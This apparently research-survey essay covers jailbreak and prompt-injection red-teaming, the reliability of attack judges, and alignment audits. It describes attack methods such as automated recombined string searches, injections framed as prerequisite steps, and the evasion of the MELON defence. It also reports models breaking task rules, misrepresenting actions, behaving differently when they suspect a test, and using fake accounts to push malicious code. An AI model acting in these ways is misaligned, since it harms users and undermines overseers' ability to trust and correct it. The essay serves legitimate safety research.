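That judgement is reasonable for severity, but "collective abilities" is broader. Hundreds of people are useful partly because they think of different things, and the 18 strategies missing from Anvil's sample are part of their collective ability. In an aggregate measure, very severe jailbreaks of familiar kinds can outweigh those missing strategies. The comparison also covered only the biological half of the goal, and Anthropic was judging its own work. The roadmap still lists bug bounties among the company's methods for assessing the threat of jailbreaks, which makes sense given the strategy counts.

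### Inventing attacks or recombining them

Six strategies appeared only in Anvil's sample, but Claude did not necessarily invent them. They may have been in its training data, or a researcher may have suggested them. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-Red's fake chain of thought, a trick that people also found. Researchers need to know which ideas an agent started with to tell whether it invented a strategy or recombined existing ones.

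*Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close. Its agents write programs that search for the meaningless strings described in the first section, with full access to the target's internals, instead of writing messages to the target. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results for 33 published methods and a fixed budget of computing power. The agent read this material, wrote a new method, ran it, studied the result and started again, for about 100 rounds. Each method's score was the loss, which measures how unlikely the target is to produce the text the attacker wants, so lower is better.

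The new methods worked much better than the old ones. The best new method got 80% of 40 harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. In another experiment, the agent developed a method by making three small models produce random words. That method then succeeded in all 50 prompt-injection tests on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist such attacks. The best published method succeeded in 82%, even after the researchers had tuned it.

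Nearly all of this progress came from known techniques. In one run, the agent combined one method's way of smoothing its calculations with another's way of ranking possible changes. In the random-word run, it merged two published methods, merged the result with another variant, and then adjusted the settings over 46 versions, one of which had the lowest loss of the run.

Claude's improvements went beyond ordinary tuning. Optuna, a standard program for finding good settings, also ran 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. Claude beat the best of these results by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss about ten times lower. Choosing which existing parts to combine evidently takes some skill.

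*Claudini* calls genuinely new ideas "rare". They appeared mainly when the search got stuck and Claude added ways to escape, such as changing part of the string at random after a long period without progress. One of these, iterated local search, was new to these attacks but is a general technique that specialists had described by 2003. It was part of the method that achieved 80% on the OpenAI model. In the random-word run, however, the methods with new escape mechanisms had losses of 0.37 or more, compared with 0.12 for the best recombination.

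The researchers then took away the library and left the agents with only GCG, the best-known method. Claude's best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and a GPT-5.5 agent's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Both agents still had internet access, so the test did not isolate their ability to invent a method from scratch. Claude found another published method online. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings, until it noticed a Claude agent working on the same machines, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from before that point.

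The agents were more original in finding ways around the rules. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it exceeded the permitted string length and searched for lucky random starting points. This lowered the loss in training but did not help against new targets. With the full library, GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that the string had room for the words the target was supposed to produce, so it put them there. This broke no rule, but the researchers excluded the result because they wanted better search methods.

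*Claudini* attributes the lack of new ideas partly to the set-up. The agents had to run a complete attack to test anything, whereas a human researcher can try out half-formed ideas and investigate why they fail. The score may also have contributed, because an agent is more likely to lower its loss in the next round by improving a method that already works than by starting on an unfamiliar one, which will probably do worse at first. The researchers therefore regard their results as a lower bound. Companies have also released stronger models since then.

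Another experiment seems to contradict the library result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to repair faults such as deception. The best agent methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

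Although the task was repair rather than attack, the two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues' agents searched the published literature before proposing a method, so they already had access to many human ideas. *Claudini*'s agents could go online but were not told to look for earlier methods. An idea someone has in a day's work is also likely to add less than 33 working programs with their results. Both experiments suggest that agents depend heavily on what people have published, and that once they have it, a little extra human advice makes no great difference.

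People can also supply the main idea for an attack and have a program carry it out, as UK AISI did with its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers. Only one attack had fully succeeded against those classifiers in more than 3,700 hours of earlier human red teaming.

Recombination is enough to break many defences, so *Claudini* argues that developers should treat this kind of automated search as the minimum test for a new defence. Failing the test shows that a defence is not robust, but a defence that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack based on an idea that is in neither the library nor the agent's training data.

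For now, people seem to be the better source of new attack strategies. Anvil already gets better results than people do from most of the strategies they share, so paying people to repeat those is wasteful. Developers could instead offer a bounty for attacks that fit none of the known clusters, even if they draw only mildly harmful answers. They could then give each new strategy to Anvil to find out how much harm it can do.

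## Scoring attacks and interpreting a low success rate

Every attack success rate depends on a rule about which breaks count, like the one Anthropic used in its hacking test, and on the judge that applies it. The judge makes a false positive when it counts a harmless or useless reply as a break, and a false negative when it misses a real break. False negatives lower *j*, the chance that the judge recognises a failure. False positives make a target look weaker than it is, and an attacker can learn to cause them.

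### Harmless, useless and unfamiliar replies

Many false positives are harmless responses in which the target promises to help but then gives only vague or hedged advice. The judge scores the attack as a success because of the promise. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, gives this as the main reason a single automated judge overcounts successes.

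Useless replies are harder to classify. The target may comply with a request for help with a crime but give incorrect instructions. A developer testing whether the target's refusal training withstood the attack should count that reply as a success for the attacker, but a developer estimating the danger to the public should not.

The argument that jailbreaks make a model's answers useless is also becoming weaker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced Claude models' performance on five tests of ability. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. UK AISI's automated attack on safeguard classifiers barely reduced the models' performance.

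False negatives are most likely with harms that the judge's makers did not have in mind. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that the datasets behind most content-safety classifiers contain few if any examples of malware or data theft, so these classifiers will probably recognise them poorly. Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time, because people who check a judge usually read only the replies it flagged.

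### How often judges are wrong

Precision and recall describe a judge's errors. Precision is the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both for four judges on 596 replies from HarmBench, each labeled by three people. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's creators had trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short grading instruction.

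| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report | Correct verdicts reversed by harmless wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 100% |

The fourth column follows from Gao's other figures. People considered 45% of the replies harmful, but a tester could have reported anything from 3% to 53% for the same replies, depending on the judge. Stronger judges would probably do better than these small models, and Gao did not tune the grading instructions. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench built this set of replies to validate it.

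Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. But precision depends on how often attacks really succeed, so a value measured on one target may be very wrong for another. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies in this set. If only 1% of attacks on a target succeeded, the same error rates would produce a reported success rate of 17%, and only about 6% of the flagged replies would be real successes. The false-alarm rate would probably be much lower for a robust model, because most failed attacks on it end in a plain refusal, which is easier to judge than many of Gao's harmless replies. But if 1% of attacks succeeded, even a 1% false-alarm rate would make about half of the reported successes false.

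For the last column, Gao took replies that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, such as a polite introduction or a fictional frame, without changing the harmful part. A single sentence of refusal at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. Two people then checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, found that all 80 were still harmful. In two of those disagreements, the refusal had misled one of the people too.

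The classifier resisted such wrapping, but its weights are public. Gao used them in an optimisation program to find meaningless strings that reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts.

Automated scoring was less accurate on harder material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attack methods on four open models and kept the replies flagged by the automated judge StrongREJECT. It then collected human ratings for 6,642 of them, and people rated only 1,437, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the 22% and 78% figures, but its distribution of ratings agrees with the counts.) The raters counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, so the other 78% were refusals or evasions.

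The researchers then tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this collection. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. This result overstates how badly judges do in ordinary use, because the collection leaves out the plain refusals that StrongREJECT had already dismissed. But the doubtful cases that remain determine the success rate of an attack on a robust target.

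*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a model judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its prompt as well as on the model. Two studies that use the same model as judge may therefore not be comparable if they prompt it differently.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

An attacker can benefit from false positives without learning anything, just by trying often enough. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Over 10,000 attempts at one goal, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. The tester will then record a break even if the target never fails.

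Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to the characters of a prompt, can use many attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

Training makes the problem worse, because an attacker trained on a judge's verdicts repeats whatever the judge rewards. Suppose an attacker starts by using two kinds of prompt equally often. The first kind breaks the target 2% of the time. The second never does, but it elicits harmless fiction full of alarming words, which the judge flags 20% of the time. The judge rewards both results equally, so the second kind gets ten times as much reinforcement, and the attacker soon uses almost nothing else. The reported success rate rises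 from 11% towards 20%, while the real rate falls from 1% towards zero. The curiosity-driven attacker that drew odd remarks about college football had found false positives of this kind.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that uses a judge's score to guide its search. For the attacks they tracked, the researchers saw no consistent rise during optimisation in how harmful people found the replies. The paper also cites work by Panfilov and others on a different source of false positives, in which the target gives a deceptive answer that only sounds harmful.

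The usual precaution is to score the finished attacks with a judge that was not used in training. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used GPT-4o for this and found substantial agreement between the automated scores and human ratings. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker with a model judge but scored its attacks on unfamiliar goals with separate detectors, so its modest improvement on those goals is unlikely to come from gaming the training judge.

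Scoring with a fixed rule is better still where one exists. The training loop in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps the scorer separate from the attacker, so developers can replace a model judge with a rule. To test whether a target refuses too much, for example, the loop only has to record whether it refused. Filters like those OpenAI applied to GPT-Red's attacks remove some uninformative wins, but they don't correct a judge's errors in scoring the target's replies.

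A panel of judges helps less than one might expect because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on the replies that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy on those replies would have stayed at about 54%.

### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, before and after re-scoring

Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used a panel in a June 2026 study of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks, so attacker refusals could not distort the results. The attacker saw only the targets' replies.

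Franco ran four families of attack: the adaptive methods PAIR and TAP, the persuasion method PAP, and h4rm3l, which applies fixed disguises such as ciphers, split-up requests and role-play templates. A fast scorer guided the search during the attacks. Three other models then re-scored every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least two rated harmful.

The June study gives only the rates after re-scoring. In a later revision, Franco had five newer models re-score the successes, required four of them to agree, and published the share of apparent successes that survived. The rates before re-scoring follow from those shares:

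| Target and attack | Before re-scoring | Confirmed by two of three judges | Confirmed by four of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, PAIR | 49% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.8, TAP | 16% | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8, PAP | 5.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, h4rm3l | not reported | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| Fable 5, PAIR | 16% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Fable 5, TAP | 8.4% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Fable 5, PAP | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
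| Fable 5, h4rm3l | not reported | 0.04% | 0.04% |

PAIR looks like by far the best attack on Opus 4.8 before re-scoring, but TAP is ahead afterward. This comparison is approximate because the PAIR runs covered only some of the subjects. PAIR could send up to 96 messages per request, which gave the first scorer many chances to make a mistake. If the scorer wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200, 96 harmless replies would produce at least one false positive 38% of the time.

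PAIR also stopped as soon as the scorer marked a reply as a success, so a false positive both inflated the first column and ended the search before the attacker could find a real break. Re-scoring removes the false success but does not resume the search. The panel also was not shown successful replies that the first scorer had missed, so the confirmed rates are lower bounds on what these attacks could achieve.

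The first panel was weaker than it looked because one of its three judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the apparent successes, so a majority needed only one of the other two. The new judges are also uneven. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the cases and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Franco retested the models' ranking at every possible threshold for how many judges must agree, and Fable 5 did best at all of them. Fable 5.1, a third model added in the revision, did worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree but slightly better when one or two were enough.

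Franco also read a small sample of the replies to Fable 5.1's persuasion attacks that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth began with a refusal or an educational framing but then supplied the harmful material. Targets therefore produce, without a researcher's help, the kind of reply that fooled Gao's judges.

The fixed disguises almost never worked. Against Opus 4.8, they had 85 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts. TAP's success rate is measured per request instead of per attempt, and covers a search of many messages. Each request was tried in six disguises, so the disguises succeeded on at most 85 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.1%, compared with 11.5% for TAP. Against Fable 5, the disguises succeeded on at most 0.3% of requests and TAP on 6.1%. A developer who tested these models only with old disguises would have concluded that they were almost unbreakable.

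However, an attack that gets no feedback can sometimes succeed almost as often as one that does. PAP gets none, yet it succeeded on 7.6% of requests against Fable 5.1, compared with 8.8% for TAP. Against Fable 5, PAP succeeded on only 0.4%. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase.

Fable 5's low rates also depend partly on how often it replied. It gave a non-empty reply to only 56% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty reply cannot harm anyone, so the overall rate is the right one for comparing the systems as users encounter them. But if a later version replied more often, TAP's success rate against it could rise towards 10% even if it resisted attacks equally well when it replied.

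### What zero successes establish

Some tests end with no successes. Suppose that an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, and all of them fail. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)^1000. It equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If 1,000 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3% per attempt. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For *n* attempts that all fail, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

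A rate of 0.3% would still yield about 30 successes in 10,000 attempts. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

Weaknesses in the attacker or the judge raise the bound. If the attacker refused to write 400 of the 1,000 attacks, only 600 count, and the bound is 0.5%. If the judge recognises only 17% of real breaks, as Qwen2.5-7B did, the bound is about 1.7%. Repetition can raise it the most. If the attacker used 20 ideas 50 times each, and success depended entirely on the idea, the test amounts to 20 independent attempts and the bound is 14%.

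The bound applies only to attacks sampled from this attacker in the same way. It does not cover strategies this attacker never uses, or other attackers, whether people or newer models.

A low average success rate can also hide one very good attack. If one attempt in 10,000 uses a template that always works and the rest fail, the average is 0.01%, but anyone who has the template will succeed on the first try.

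### Forecasting rare failures

The calculation above ignores that some failed prompts come closer to working than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how close a prompt comes by its elicitation probability, the chance that the target produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers the prompt once. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The method estimates the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

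The researchers first measure the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt in a small test set and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

This stretches out the differences between very small probabilities. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, the highest scores in many kinds of data follow a simple pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

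*Q*(*n*) ≈ (log *n* + *b*)/*a*

with constants *a* and *b*. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. With this tenfold increase in prompts, −log *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this pattern continues, the best prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 0.2%, and the best in a million has a probability of 6.5%. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen every one fail.

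Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A helpful-only Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, including test sets as small as 100 prompts, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores was too low in 72% of cases.

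In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model but misses other equally harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt's probability of success would exceed one half.

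The forecasts can also help a developer choose an attacker. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

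The method assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extremes, which may not be true of a small test set. It also assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may change their prompts in response to the model. So although the forecast is a much better estimate than the crude 3/*n* bound, it still applies only to the same attacker working at a larger scale.

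### Defences against an attacker that adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. For each one, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to the defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences.

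The Spotlighting defence marks the trusted parts of the text that an agent reads, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A standard set of fixed prompt injections succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time. Nasr and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests changes to the attacks, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against this attack, because the agent treats the malicious task as part of fulfilling that request.

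Defences trained on known attacks did no better. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, which Claude's recombined methods later broke in the *Claudini* experiment, had a reported success rate of 2% on the fixed set, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Separate detectors that screen for malicious text also failed, three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The attacker could see the detectors' confidence scores, which many outside attackers could not see.

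A defence called MELON is easier to beat when the attacker has a description of how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs, since those actions must come from injected text. An attacker with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With a full description, the attacker's search found injections that took effect only in the first run, and success rose to 95%.

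Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in each one. A developer who had relied on the search alone would have missed working attacks in almost a third of these scenarios. But the comparison is between one program and the combined efforts of a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search.

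These results are unlikely to be scoring errors, because the researchers checked all the attacks by hand. However, they deliberately gave the attacks generous budgets, so a defence that they broke might still stop a casual attacker. They consider detectors useful for that purpose. They also note that a test of this kind cannot prove a defence robust, and can at most show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

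### The disputed jailbreak of Fable 5

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a hacker known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several agents to write the prompts and published screenshots with information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

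Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The model's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from it, and persuading it to continue after a refusal does not disable them. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 (the system hands requests on sensitive subjects to the less capable Opus 4.8) and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce really dangerous content.

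Anthropic and Pliny were using different definitions of "jailbreak". The usual broad definition includes talking Fable 5 out of any refusal, even if the answer is mundane. Anthropic reserved the word for breaks that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous. Pliny's screenshots are reasonable evidence of a jailbreak in the broad sense but not in Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of which model wrote which reply, because it depends on the company's own records.

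A second dispute had larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon reported getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a widely used product. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, although the company expected someone eventually would. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that much weaker models, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The government lifted the controls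 on 30 June.

Anthropic drafted a severity scale with other companies to settle such arguments in future. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If the jailbreak adds nothing to the attacker's abilities, its severity is zero and the other factors aren't scored. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find the vulnerability, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

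The scale is useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but it does not measure how robust a safeguard is. A break with zero severity can still reveal a gap in a classifier, and the same gap might let through something worse from a more capable model. For example, Anthropic considered the behaviour in the Amazon report harmless but still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and also flags more innocent coding requests. The 99% figure applies to a known attack, so it does not measure how well the classifier would hold up against someone who adapts the technique.

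## What these limits mean for overseeing stronger systems

Jailbreaks and prompt injections require an attacker, but a model can also misbehave when nobody wants it to, for example by lying to its user about a mistake or secretly sabotaging its work. Developers look for this with alignment audits, in which a tester puts the model in a situation where it could misbehave and observes what it does. Language models already run many of these audits, and they will probably run more as the systems being tested become more capable than the people who check them.

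An automated auditor has the same weaknesses as an automated attacker. It may hold back, think of too few situations, play them out badly or misjudge the result. It also has to find the fault without asking the target to show it, and the target may recognise the test.

### Why audits are harder than misuse tests

In a misuse test, the attacker can request harmful output directly. If the target replies with working instructions for a weapon, the judge needs little besides the reply. An auditor testing for deception can't request it directly, because a model that deceives a customer on its operator's orders has shown only that it follows instructions, and the audit is meant to find out whether it would deceive anyone unprompted. The judge therefore has to read the whole transcript and decide what information the model had, what its instructions allowed and whether anyone prompted the deception.

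People may also disagree about whether an act was bad. If a model doing a company's accounts finds signs of fraud and emails a regulator, one person may approve, while another may think software should never contact the authorities on its own initiative. Developers testing for jailbreaks can usually write down in advance which answers they forbid, but they can't list every unwelcome thing an agent might do with a company's email account.

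The auditor also needs a believable situation. A jailbreak can use an absurd story and still succeed, since the instructions it extracts are just as dangerous. But if the evidence of fraud is too obvious, or the regulator's address is in the first file, the model may treat an audit as fiction, and its choice reveals little about how it would act at a real company. The auditor has to invent the employees, documents and tool outputs, and keep them consistent over a long conversation.

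### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore. In an example from Anthropic, the researcher tests whether a model would resort to blackmail to preserve its goals by casting it as an email-monitoring agent at a fictional company. An auditor model then acts out the scenario with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other traits. UK AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

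Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a run in which two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each tried 181 seed instructions on every target model. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored the 362 transcripts for each target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Newer models have since replaced most of these models.

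Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how many of the seeds give the model an opportunity to misbehave, a proportion that Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. A score of 0.1 therefore does not mean that a model misbehaves in a tenth of its real work. The seeds also limit what an audit can find. Anthropic added 70 seeds for this version, on subjects such as collusion between agents, and asked outsiders to contribute more.

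Much of the work on version 2.0 went into making the situations believable. Some clues that reveal a test are unavoidable, since a test of whether a model abuses private information has to give it private information. Others come from the auditor's mistakes, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results or a temptation that is too obvious. To remove the avoidable clues, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's steps and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. On Claude models, these changes together cut the rate at which targets showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3%. The new seeds alone cut it by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%. Anthropic expected unvoiced suspicion to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

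Several models also took fewer unrequested actions in the more realistic audits. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that the opportunity to misbehave now came later, among mundane material, and some targets missed it. This is a likelier explanation for the drop than the one someone might have inferred from the scores alone, that the models behaved better when they believed the situation was real. The more naturally an auditor hides an opportunity, the more audits it has to run before a target comes across one.

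Later methods use more material from real deployments. Dish, an add-on to Petri 3.0, runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in a real product. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI study from June 2026, starts from real conversations with the identifying details removed and has the new model continue them. This gives the target far fewer signs that it is being tested. But past conversations probably contain few of the situations auditors most want to examine, such as a chance to disable the model's own monitoring.

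### Targets that suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. Newer models also still suspect very often that they are being tested. In one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

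The 96% counts episodes in which the model raised the possibility of a test, which is much weaker than being sure of one. Every episode was an evaluation, so the figure doesn't show how often the model raises that possibility during ordinary work. If it did so in 96% of real tasks as well, this would not help it distinguish tests from real tasks, and its behavior in tests could be a fair sample of its behavior elsewhere.

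The worst case is still serious. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it classifies an input as a likely test, which it does in 96% of audits but never in real use. Out of 1,000 audits without a failure, only about 40 would give information about how it behaves in real use. By the calculation in the previous section, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in real use would be about 7%, instead of 0.3%.

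The evidence on how models' behaviour changes when they suspect a test is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI, where agents working on long tasks met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving better because they suspected a test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective shifted the results substantially, and telling it a wrong objective shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

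A small experiment on Anthropic's models points to the more familiar worry that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the older Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's supposed objective matters more than the mere fact of being tested.

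Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a result from the Mythos 5.2 system card, the document Anthropic published about the model's testing. In 43% of audit transcripts, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

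This ambiguity has already led to a disagreement about a real incident. In a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, including using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated.

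A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation gives evaluators more reason to doubt its good behaviour than to excuse its bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In the original incident, the model's mistaken belief that the situation was simulated had affected a real person.

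### Planted faults

Auditors also need to know how often they miss a fault, which researchers can measure by planting faults in models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They mostly tested versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

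They planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess to the behaviour, and the one that also penalised confessions directly worked better. Combining the 14 behaviours with each planting method and each method of training against confession produced 56 models.

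The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then named ten behaviours it suspected. A classifier counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. The table shows how often audits succeeded when the agent had different tools in addition to ordinary chat.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
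| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model sets up varied chats and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Helper model writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second model to write many different prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts for these techniques itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. Variety therefore seems to help audits the same way it helps attacks, by raising *c*, the chance that an attempt is relevant to the fault.

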